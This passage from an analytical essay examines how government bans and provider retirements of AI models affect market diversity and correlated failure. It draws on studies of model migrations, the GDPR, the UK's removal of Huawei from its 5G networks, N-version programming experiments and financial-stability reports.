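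The oldest case is Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. They estimated that Italian output on the code-hosting site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. Many Italians thus appear to have evaded the block and gone back to the same model. A block this easy to evade briefly disrupts people's work but does little to change the mix of models in use.

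### What developers do when a provider retires a model

Providers often withdraw models, while governments have done so only a few times. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what happened to software that relied on retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim searched GitHub for commits (recorded changes to a program's code) that mentioned moving away from a retired model or service, and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects. Of these, 3,933 matched an official retirement that had already taken effect. Two people checked a sample of 300 by hand, and Kim used their judgements to correct for false matches.

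An estimated 82% of the genuine migrations came after the shutdown date, and the typical one came 39 days late. Among the late migrations that the checkers judged genuine, 40% repaired something that had stopped working, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and most of the rest were cleanup. Emergency repairs therefore made up about a third of all genuine migrations.

Some failures went unnoticed because the software hid them. One program returned a fixed answer when the model failed, so it identified every dog that users photographed as a golden retriever.

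Few developers switched providers when their model was retired. Of the 2,236 commits that named the new model, 8% moved to a different provider, 16% added a second provider, and roughly 70% stayed with the same provider, usually taking the successor it recommended. Developers who had suffered a failure were as likely to switch as those who had not.

Longer notice went with a smaller share of late migrations. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, only 13 or 14% of migrations came late. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and between 79 and 98% of migrations came late. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by a little over 60%. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the year's notice is a single case and leaving that service meant rewriting code,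 which may have made people plan ahead. For one OpenAI model with six months' notice, 97% of migrations still came late. A deadline also has to be firm. Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash by two months, and Kim found no rush to migrate before either date.

The finding that only 8% switched company is weak evidence of what would happen if a whole provider were banned. Most developers moved to the next model from the same company, and a ban would remove that option. Everyone would have to leave, including developers who have built their prompts and tools around that company's models and have never tried another. They would have to switch without a migration guide from a company that wants to keep them as customers. Their alternatives may also be limited, since an agency or a bank can move only to models that its own rules allow.

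For most users, the June suspension was like a retirement without notice, because Anthropic's older models remained available, whereas the Pentagon exclusion removed the company entirely. Kim's results therefore help explain why Anthropic lost so little share in June, but not where the Pentagon's work went.

### When everyone switches at once

A policy shock creates a risk even if it leaves the number of models unchanged, because many customers have to switch at once. When customers switch at different times, the early ones discover problems that the provider or later customers can fix. After a sudden order, thousands of organisations may start using the same substitute in the same week, before any of them has learned how it behaves on their work.

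Retirements already produce rushes of this kind. Anthropic shut down three models with about 60 days' notice each. In the week after each shutdown, Kim counted 25 times as many migrations as in a normal week beforehand. After the Assistants API closed, migrations were only twice the normal rate. Most developers also change models without measuring the effect. Fewer than 5% of the commits mentioned a test suite for checking the new model's answers, and only 11% added any code that could serve as a check.

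A substitute can reach different decisions from the model it replaces even when both work properly. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) examined models used as evaluators, which approve or decline cases. Four open-weight models each answered the same 50 cases three times. For each pair of models, Ku and Siddiqui counted the cases in which the two models' usual answers differed.

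Groq, a company that hosts models for customers, had recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. This switch flipped 19 of the 50 decisions (38%). Another recommended replacement, GPT-OSS 20B for Llama 3.1 8B, flipped 32 (64%). Random variation can't explain changes of this size, since the models almost always gave the same decision when asked again. The study's other figures, 52% and 30%, compare a smaller and a larger model from the same family, so they don't measure the effect of a replacement.

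These percentages measure how often the models disagreed and don't show which model was right. In the comparison that produced the 64% result, the old model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost any stricter model would have changed many decisions. Ku and Siddiqui matched old models with replacements only after the answers existed, and the models had run with different settings, such as a much higher limit on response length for the newer ones. With 50 cases, the true rate behind the 38% could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%.

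The direction of the changes matters more for correlated failure than their exact number. Llama 3.3 70B approved 23 of the cases and its replacement only 6. Of the 19 decisions that flipped, 18 went from approval to refusal. A drop of 17 approvals requires at least 17 flips, so nearly all of the disagreement came from the new model being stricter, and very little from the two models ranking cases differently. If a hundred organisations made this change in the same week, they would all start refusing people they would have approved a few days earlier, and an applicant refused by one could expect to be refused by the others.

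### Notice and tested fallbacks

An organisation could find a shift like this before it did any harm by running 50 of its own past cases through the new model. But it needs the old model's answers for comparison, and it can't get them after a sudden suspension. It can prepare by saving a set of representative cases with the current model's decisions while that model is still available, and testing possible replacements on them from time to time. Ku and Siddiqui propose keeping a fuller package of evidence for each important decision, because laws that require companies to keep records for years don't require anyone to keep the model running.

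Users who are able to switch models may not have tested the switch. In Kim's data, only 3% of migrations took place in software that reaches its models through a router or a similar layer, and 70% of those were late, nearly the same share as elsewhere, even though such software should be easy to move. Kim concludes that the layer makes the repair smaller. The figures don't clearly support this, since the typical repair added 20 lines of code with a layer and 8 without one, perhaps because projects that use such layers are more complex. Experience didn't help much either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of late migrations was 73% both the first time and afterwards.

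A fallback also has to remain available under the order that removes the main model. An older model from the same company was enough in June, but it would have been useless to the Pentagon in February. Switching to a second company from the same country would not protect an organisation against a ban on all of that country's models. A government agency needs a replacement that has already passed its security approval, because approval can take a long time. Anthropic waited 18 months for the Pentagon to clear it for classified work.

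Governments can reduce the risk by giving notice, though some reasons for acting are too urgent to allow much. If officials believe that attackers are already exploiting a model, months of notice would give the attackers more time. A dispute over contract terms is less urgent. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, even though it called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. That gave it time to test alternatives while Claude kept working. Civilian agencies had to stop using Anthropic's models within days.

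## Lasting rules that leave fewer suppliers or add new ones

Rules that stay in force for years change the market slowly. Some impose fixed costs, such as lawyers, audits and paperwork, that barely affect a large supplier but that a small one may be unable to afford. Others limit customers to an approved list of suppliers. A rule may also set requirements that every supplier has to meet, so that their models behave more alike even if there are as many as before.

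### Compliance costs and cautious customers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives some idea of how compliance costs affect a market. Since 25 May 2018, it has required firms to limit the personal data they handle, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue for violations.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors as it loads a page, so outsiders can see which ones a site uses. Throughout 2018, the researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded each site's vendors.

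A week after the law took effect, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors. Most sites kept the biggest ones. When a site had used Google's advertising platform alongside a rival and then dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. The market's concentration index rose by 17%, from 0.0146 to 0.0171, so the effective number of vendors fell from 68 to 58. Google and Facebook account for all of this rise, and concentration among the other vendors fell by 6%.

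Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year. The overall index was within 1% of its starting level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading much into the later figures, because the market was growing anyway and they had no clean control group. Weak enforcement may also explain why the effect faded. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites could return to their old practices at little risk. A rule enforced from the first day might have a more lasting effect.

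These results are better evidence about cautious customers than about struggling suppliers. A website that wants to reduce its legal risk may keep the vendor with the best product, or the one it trusts most to comply, so smaller vendors lose business even if they can afford the paperwork.

The main evidence on suppliers leaving the market altogether comes from phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. In total, about a third of the available apps left, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs. Many of the missing new apps would have found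 users, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall.

A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the study has no control group and leaves out a key variable, so it probably overstates how many apps the law drove out. The lack of a control group is a weakness because apps from Israel, India, Japan and three other places outside the EU disappeared at about the same rate as European ones. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign of the law's global reach, but we would see the same pattern if Google had removed apps for its own reasons. They answer that Google's known purges came well before or well after the law. The fall in new apps is better supported, because it also happened in Apple's store, where Google's policies don't apply.

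The app study is mostly relevant to AI products built on models. A compliance bill of a million dollars could close a small firm that sells a fine-tuned model, but it is trivial compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading base model costs. If a third of AI products disappeared, customers would have less choice, but the number of underlying base models might stay the same.

The study of web vendors is closer, since large AI customers also use many suppliers and can drop some of them. But the 17% rise comes from a market with dozens of significant vendors, and AI is much more concentrated than that. Two of the study's categories make better comparisons:

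| Market | Effective number before the GDPR | One week after |
|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Audience measurement | 2.4 | 2.3 |

On Vercel's gateway in June 2026, the effective number of AI providers was 4.5 by tokens and 2.3 or 2.4 by spending. If AI customers reacted to a rule like the GDPR the way websites did, they would shift only slightly towards the leading providers, because those providers already have most of the business.

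The EU's AI Act also differs from the GDPR in that its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with the most computing power, which only large developers can afford to build. Like the GDPR, though, it sets maximum fines as a percentage of worldwide revenue. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with few European visitors cut more vendors than websites with many. They suspect that this kind of fine was the reason, because the possible penalty was just as large for websites with less European business to justify the risk. An AI provider with few customers in a country might respond to such fines by leaving the country.

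China's rules work more like an approved list. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering chatbots and similar services to the public there, so a model that fails is unavailable no matter how much its developer can spend on compliance.

### Huawei and the two remaining vendors

An approved list does little harm to diversity if many suppliers qualify. The UK's removal of the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks shows what can happen when few do. In January 2020 the government planned only to keep Huawei out of sensitive parts of the networks and cap its share elsewhere at 35%. After new American sanctions on Huawei, the government decided in July that operators must remove all of the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

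The government foresaw the loss of diversity. In November 2020 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published a plan to deal with it, the *5G Supply Chain Diversification Strategy*. The plan warned that the UK now depended on Ericsson and Nokia for its radio access equipment, which connects phones to the network, and called this "an intolerable resilience risk".

Finding a third supplier was difficult. ZTE had 11% of the world market, but it was also Chinese, and the government considered it too risky. Samsung had 5%, and the smaller firms did not sell a full range of equipment. The first 5G equipment also had to work with each operator's existing 4G network, which favoured the companies that had built that network. The UK provided only about 2% of the suppliers' worldwide mobile revenue, too little to change the market alone.

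DCMS proposed to support Ericsson and Nokia, attract new suppliers, and promote common interfaces that would let operators combine radio equipment from different companies, an approach called Open RAN. The government committed £250 million and set an ambition, which all four mobile operators endorsed, for open equipment to carry 35% of mobile traffic by 2030.

Four years later, the market was more concentrated. The Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Council (2024), the government's advisory body, found that Ericsson had replaced Huawei as the largest supplier of 5G radio equipment and that no newcomer had entered at scale. It also worried that Ericsson dominated the mobile core (the central part of a network), which the programme had not tried to diversify. The UK's *Government response to the Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification Advisory Council report* (2025) accepted these findings.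 It acknowledged that restricting Huawei had increased reliance on a few vendors, said that this "was expected", and maintained that removing the company would make the networks safer.

Samsung had been the best hope for a third supplier. It was Vodafone's main partner in a plan to replace Huawei's equipment at about 2,500 sites. But in 2025 Vodafone's British business merged with Three. The new company chose Ericsson for 10,000 sites and Nokia for 7,000, in an eight-year contract reported in Bloomberg's *Vodafone Picks Ericsson, Nokia for £2 Billion Network Buildout* (2025). Samsung got no part of the contract, and TelecomTV's *Samsung squeezed out of VodafoneThree’s £2bn UK network refresh* describes the UK as "becoming a de facto Ericsson/Nokia duopoly" and casts doubt on whether the 35% ambition will survive. Converge Digest reports that Virgin Media O2, another large operator, also chose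 Ericsson for most of its radio network and Nokia for the rest.

Each of these operators has a second supplier in case the first one fails. But they have chosen the same pair, so a fault in Ericsson's equipment could hit both networks at once. The council warned that decisions that are sensible for each operator can leave the whole country dependent on one or two vendors.

The £250 million programme paid for laboratories, research and trials before ending in March 2026, according to the UK government's *Open Networks Research and Development Fund*. ISPreview's *Government Publish Results from 19 UK 5G Open Network Projects* (2026) describes 19 of its projects, which together received about £80 million. One used open equipment to carry customers' calls and data during a rugby international at Twickenham Stadium. Others produced prototypes and test sites. The programme therefore showed that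 alternative equipment can work under heavy demand, but it did not bring a third large supplier into the national networks.

This is partly because an operator can buy open equipment from a single company. In a survey of operators, Analysys Mason (2026) found that 24% had adopted Open RAN from one vendor, up from 16% a year earlier, while the share combining several vendors stayed at 8%. Combining vendors' equipment takes more work and skills that are harder to find, and many operators prefer to have one company to hold responsible when something breaks. Open equipment from one vendor still has some value, because the operator can replace it more easily in an emergency.

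The council distinguishes a market that has few suppliers from one in which customers choose the same supplier despite having alternatives. Outside secure government networks, AI is closer to the second case. Dozens of models are on sale, and software can often switch between them with little new code, yet customers may still all pick the same one. The British experience suggests that making suppliers interchangeable won't spread customers among them unless customers also have a reason to choose different ones.

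AI markets adjust much faster than mobile networks. DeepSeek rose on Vercel's gateway in about two months, while a radio contract can last eight years. A ban on one AI provider therefore needn't leave a gap for long if customers are free to try newcomers. But if each newcomer needs security approval, as on the Pentagon's classified networks, replacing a supplier could take almost as long as it has in telecoms.

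### When the survivors share a trait

When a rule removes some products, those that remain are more likely to share whatever trait let them pass. The GDPR had a mild effect of this kind. Of the apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, 30% left Google's store within a quarter, compared with 16% of other apps. If half of all apps had asked for such information beforehand, these departures would have reduced that share to about 45%.

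The law intended this, and less intrusive apps have no obvious tendency to fail together. Selection adds to correlated failure only when the shared trait makes a particular failure more likely, or when suppliers all satisfy the rule in the same way. Suppose a government admits only models that pass one published security test. Developers will train their models to pass it, and an attack the test leaves out may then work on all of them. Having several models could then give less protection, even if the number of models stayed the same or grew.

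In US military procurement, the trait is a supplier's willingness to let the government decide how to use its model. The Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified systems by May 2026, but if all of them accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic refused, none can use its contract to stop a lawful use for which its model is unfit. If officials wrongly decided that AI was reliable enough for some weapon, no supplier would have a contractual right to stop them.

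Contract terms do not directly change how a model responds, but suppliers could try to satisfy the customer by training their military models to refuse fewer requests. If one model then carried out an improper order, another would be less likely to refuse it.

The government sees a greater danger in a supplier's power to refuse. If many military units depend on one model, its developer could disable all of them at once by withdrawing or restricting it, perhaps during an operation. This would also be a correlated failure, with the developer as the common cause. In the government's view, a rule that admits only suppliers who give up that power makes every admitted model safer to depend on.

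The argument is strongest for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch those off. It is weaker for the copies of Claude that the Pentagon already had, which Anthropic could not control. A developer could still build unwanted behaviour into a model before delivering it, which was the danger the appeals court in Washington had in mind. But any developer could do that, whatever its contract allowed.

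The Pentagon could also have protected itself by keeping several suppliers with different policies. If Anthropic had refused some use, the department could have turned to another company while keeping one supplier prepared to object. This works only if the alternatives are ready to take over, and a commander may reasonably not want to change models in the middle of an operation.

Excluding a supplier over its terms could also discourage new companies from entering the market. The Congressional Research Service cites a letter from former defence officials, academics and technology policy leaders, who warned that the result of blacklisting an American company is "not a marketplace any serious entrepreneur or investor can build around". Anthropic still filed for a public share offering three months after its exclusion, but a small company that depended on government contracts would be at greater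 risk.

### National models and second suppliers

Policy shocks can also add suppliers, because other countries see the risk of depending on foreign ones. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that the June suspension renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology. Within a week of the order, Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) described concern about Britain's dependence on American technology.

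Governments were already spending on domestic AI before the suspension, so it can't explain every national programme. *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026), published on 9 June, three days before the order, describes a British plan to put £1.1 billion into AI hardware and a national computing strategy that includes a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. New computers add to the models in use only if someone trains or runs a new model on them and customers choose it over those they already use. British telecoms policy stalled at that last step, because operators kept buying from Ericsson and Nokia even after public money had helped to show that alternatives worked.

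Because training a leading model from scratch is expensive, many countries may prefer to fine-tune an open-weight one. Fine-tuning an open-weight model protects them well against a foreign government's order, but perhaps very little against flaws in the base model.

Suppose five countries each fine-tune the same base model, the five versions are used equally, and any two have a similarity of 0.9. The similarity-adjusted effective number is 1/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.1. The five versions count as five separate supplies in a foreign export ban, but as little more than one if the base model has a security hole from pre-training.

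A national model can even reduce diversity. A ministry might divide its work equally between an American closed model and an unrelated Chinese open-weight model, then replace the American one with a national model built on the Chinese one. It would still have two models and would no longer depend on the US government's permission. But if the similarity between the two is again 0.9, its effective number of models would fall from 2 to about 1.05.

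The 0.9 figure is an assumption, and the real one would depend on the kind of failure and the amount of further training. Training on a country's own language and laws might remove many of the base model's errors on those subjects but not fix its security holes.

Telecoms has the same problem with components. The council warned that networks with equipment from different vendors can still have hidden concentrations, and the government's response noted that many vendors get critical parts from the same markets, often in Southeast Asia. A government that funds a national model to increase diversity could require the developer to name the base model and test whether the new model fails on the same cases as models already in use. If it does, a second supplier with a different base model, even a foreign one, would protect better against shared errors.

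## Correlated failure and the limits of diversification

Investors buy many different shares so that their losses don't all come at once. The formula they use to calculate how much this reduces risk also works for AI models.

### What each extra model adds

Suppose users divide equally among N models. In any given case, each model fails with probability p, and a failure harms everyone who uses that model. The expected share of users harmed is p, regardless of N.

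The number of models does affect how far the share swings around that average. Statisticians measure the swings by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. One model's failures have a variance of p(1 − p). For two different models, the corresponding joint term, called the covariance, is ρp(1 − p), where ρ is their error correlation. Averaging over all N² pairs, including each model paired with itself, gives

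variance = p(1 − p)[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

If ρ, the correlation between the models' failures, is 0, the models fail independently, and if it is 1, they always fail together. For values in between, once one model has failed on a case, the chance that another has also failed is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is each model's failure rate. If p is 1% and ρ is 0.6, that chance is about 60%, compared with 1% for independent models.

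Adding models shrinks the first term in the brackets but doesn't change the second, so the variance never falls below ρp(1 − p). An investor who owns shares in every company faces the same floor, because the whole market can fall at once. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* applies this formula to the trading decisions of seven models and puts the floor at about half the variance of a single model.

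The formula shows how much it matters if a ban reduces five equally used models to three:

| Error correlation ρ | Value in brackets, five models | Value in brackets, three models | Increase in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1% |

Losing a provider increases variance most when the models are most independent. When models already tend to fail together, a ban adds little variance because the variance is already high. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 have about twice the variance of three independent ones. At that correlation, adding any number of models could not reduce the variance below 60% of a single model's, whereas keeping three models and lowering their correlation to 0.3 would reduce it to 53%.

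When models have unequal shares, the concentration index H replaces 1/N. On Vercel's gateway in June 2026, a ban on Anthropic would have raised H, measured by tokens, from 0.22 to 0.26. This would have increased the variance by about 16% if the providers' errors were independent, but by only 2% if ρ was 0.6. If each pair of models has its own correlation, the value in brackets is exactly 1/D, where D is the Leinster–Cobbold effective number with error correlations as the similarities. This is a good reason to measure the similarity of AI models by how often they fail together rather than by their lineage.

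The formula assumes that all models are equally reliable, so it leaves out any benefit from banning an unusually faulty one. It also assumes that every copy of a model fails on the same case, so it overstates the swings where customers' own filters catch some of the failures.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers encountered correlated failure decades ago, when they tried to make critical programs more reliable by writing them several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. A simpler form uses two programs and treats any disagreement as a warning. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps this way, and Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Supporters assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

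Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) showed why the assumption that programs fail independently is almost always wrong. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is therefore the average of θ². If failures were independent, it would be the square of the average of θ, which is smaller by the variance of θ. Programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

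They illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected of independent coins. The extra 1% arises because both coins face the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

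The error correlation ρ is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p). Suppose that every program handles 98% of inputs correctly, and that half of the programs fail on each of the remaining 2%. The average program then fails on 1% of inputs, and ρ is about 0.5, even though no programmer copied another.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they worked through hypothetical cases. In one, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and only a tenth of programs fail on even the hardest inputs. A majority vote among five programs then cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if the programs failed independently, it would cut the rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with 5 if failures were independent.

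This example also shows that the variance formula can miss a large increase in the rarest and worst events when the average correlation is low. The error correlation here is only 0.03, which raises the variance for five models by 12% compared with independence. Yet a majority of the five programs fail together more than 20,000 times as often as independent ones would. If five AI models were used equally, most users would be harmed at once in these cases. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single correlation figure could describe how programs fail together.

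Majority voting also can't eliminate all errors. If more than half of all programmers would write programs that fail on certain inputs, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. In 1984 they ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and checked the answers against another program that had already been run on several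 million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, about 126 such tests would be expected. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two tests. Yet the average error correlation was only about 0.02.

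Many of the shared faults came from the same misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can lie in different orders. The shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes the others made.

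About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that this is because some parts of a problem are harder than others, or because testing catches one person's slips more easily than mistakes that many people make. If the second explanation is right, more testing would make each program fail less often but increase the proportion of failures that programs share. A developer who makes a model more reliable could likewise lower p while raising ρ.

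The experiment covered one problem, with student programmers and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warn that it may not extend to other software. They conclude that engineers can't calculate the benefit of several versions by assuming the versions fail independently, not that several versions are useless. AI models are very different from student programs, but the reasoning behind Eckhardt and Lee's result doesn't depend on who wrote the software, and some questions are harder than others for any model. AI models also have a source of shared failures that the student programs lacked, because developers train them on much of the same public text.

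### When clustered failures do more harm

Larger swings matter only if harm grows faster than the number of users affected. It doesn't when, for example, a million people each lose ten minutes redrafting an email. In such cases, the argument's third premise, that failing together does more harm, is false.

Clustering can even help. Suppose five firms form a supply chain that stops if any one of them does, and each firm's model fails on 1% of days. The chain stops on 1% of days if the firms share a model, but on 4.9% if they use five independent models, because those models usually fail on different days.

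The premise holds where people rely on each other as backups. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals, each model fails on one day in a hundred. If the region can absorb the patients of 20 closed hospitals, it can handle the failure of one of five equally used, independent models. It runs out of room only if two models fail on the same day, which happens about one day in a thousand. With three models, every failure closes 33 hospitals, 13 more than the region can cover. The average number of closed hospitals whose patients the region cannot absorb rises from 0.02 a day to 0.41. The variance rises by 67%, but the harm rises about twentyfold, because each model now serves more hospitals than the region can cover.

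Correlation weakens this effect too. Suppose that on six days in ten, chosen at random, the models all work or all fail together, and on the other days they fail independently, so ρ is 0.6. Going from five models to three then raises the average number of hospitals without cover from 0.49 to 0.64, about a third. Most of the harm comes from days when every model fails, and banning two of them doesn't change those days.

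Clustered failures also do extra harm if they spread to people who didn't use the failed model. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, modeled a financial market in which AI traders share part of their errors. When those errors don't affect the value of what they trade, prices swing more but nothing amplifies the losses. Feedback amplifies the losses when the traders' predictions move prices, the prices change the real value of the companies, and developers retrain the AI on the results.

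Meng and Chen estimate from the quarterly holdings of almost 11,000 large US investors that this feedback makes extreme losses 18 to 54% larger. The estimate is fragile because they infer how many investors use AI from how similar investors' holdings have become, and holdings can converge for other reasons, such as the popularity of a few technology shares. They also acknowledge that their figure for the strength of the feedback doesn't establish cause and effect. The theoretical point, that the danger of a shared error depends on what happens after it, is more useful than the number.

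### When every bank diversifies the same way

A firm that protects itself can make the system more fragile. Beale and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied this conflict in banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A bank that invests in several kinds of assets is less likely to fail. But if many banks hold the same mix of assets, losses that cause one to fail will cause the others to fail too.

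In a simple example, two banks can invest in two unrelated markets. Losses in each market follow a bell curve, and a bank fails if its losses exceed the average by at least two standard deviations of a single market's losses. If each bank picks a different market, each has a 2.3% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is only 0.05%. If both split their money evenly between the two markets, each bank's chance of failing drops to 0.23%. But because they hold the same investments, if one fails, so does the other. The chance of a double failure is therefore also 0.23%, more than four times as high as before.

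Both banks would choose to split their money. Splitting prevents so many single failures that, in this example, a regulator should keep the banks apart only if a double failure is more than about 24 times as bad as a single one. Beale and colleagues argue that damage rises disproportionately as more banks fail together. They suggest that regulators reward banks for diversifying differently from one another, which might make the system more stable and reduce the need for additional capital.

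Whether this conflict carries over to AI depends on how firms use their second model. Two firms that run different models lose service together only when both models are down. That remains true if each firm adopts the other's model as a spare, and each becomes far less likely to lose service. Spares for an outage therefore create no conflict. But a lender might instead average the credit scores of two models to smooth out their errors. If every lender averages the same two, each makes fewer bad loans but they make them at the same time, which puts them in the position of the two banks.

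Rules can also make firms act in unison when they never chose to. Suppose regulators require every bank to sell risky assets when its measured risk passes a limit, and all the banks measure risk from the same market prices. A fall in prices then pushes many of them over the limit at once. Their sales push prices down further, which raises measured risk again and forces more sales. The banks together turn a small fall into a large one, even though each followed a sensible rule.

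Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI would strengthen this kind of self-made risk. They conclude that crises would become faster and more severe because AI systems learn from common data, react quickly, and have more reason to sell when they predict that others will. Their evidence is a theoretical model, not a record of AI-driven crises. The same mechanism could lead several unrelated AI models to sell at once if they had the same data and incentives, in which case banning one of them would make little difference.

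### What financial supervisors have said and done

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described how shared AI models could threaten the whole financial system. If many lenders relied on the same model components or data, an undetected error could lead them all to misprice loans. The committee compared this to the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis. Traders who used the same few models might take similar positions and sell together under stress. Attackers might exploit a security flaw that many important firms shared, and an outage of one widely used model could leave many firms unable to make urgent payments.

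The committee also saw ways the risk could be reduced. Open-source models could keep a few vendors from dominating the market, and AI could help firms manage their risks well enough to avoid forced sales. It treated all of these as possibilities and did not estimate how likely they were.

A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". The Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

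That reassurance rests on limited information. In the Bank's 2024 survey, around half of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, so many may not know which base model a supplier's product runs on. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found similar gaps elsewhere. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, examined how authorities could track AI. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board said authorities were still at an "early stage". The board named dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets among the risks hardest to monitor, partly because firms and vendors disclose too little.

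The Bank has since started to study correlation directly. Breeden's letter describes simulations, run with authorities abroad, of when AI trading agents would herd, meaning all buy or all sell together. The work could also explore whether giving the agents different goals would reduce herding. The Bank is also preparing scenarios of AI-related shocks for its stress tests. A group of officials and firms it set up in May 2025 is looking at dependence on a few model providers. An industry taskforce the Bank supports has published two scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks for firms to test themselves against.

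In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a proposed set of 12 legally non-binding practices for firms. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), they cover concentration in a firm's AI supply chain and plans for keeping the business running if a supplier fails. Such guidance can make each bank safer without making banks different from one another. A bank can count its own suppliers, but it can't easily find out how many competitors depend on the same ones.

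Britain has a stronger tool but had not used it by the time of Breeden's letter. Since November 2024, regulators have had rules for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Treasury decides which companies the rules cover. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, chair of the Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, said the government expected to make its first decisions that year but would not name the companies under consideration.

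Supervising a critical supplier can lower p, the chance that the supplier fails, though it does not add models or make them less alike. For models that already fail together, this may be the better approach. Halving p roughly halves the variance at any correlation, and it also halves the average number of users harmed. With three models and a ρ of 0.6, adding an unlimited number of new ones would reduce the variance by only 18%. However, the regime deals with failures and disruptions in a supplier's service, and it might not cover a model that runs without interruption but misclassifies the same borrowers at every bank.

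The regime also can't stop a foreign government from suddenly cutting off a supplier. To prepare for that, supervisors could ask each bank which model it would switch to and compare the answers. If most banks named the same replacement, each plan could look sound on its own, but a single government order could move most of the industry onto one model within days.

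## When many decision makers use the same model

Firms can end up sharing a model without any government order, because each picks the best one on sale. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can leave them worse off even if the model works as intended.

### Two firms and one strong candidate

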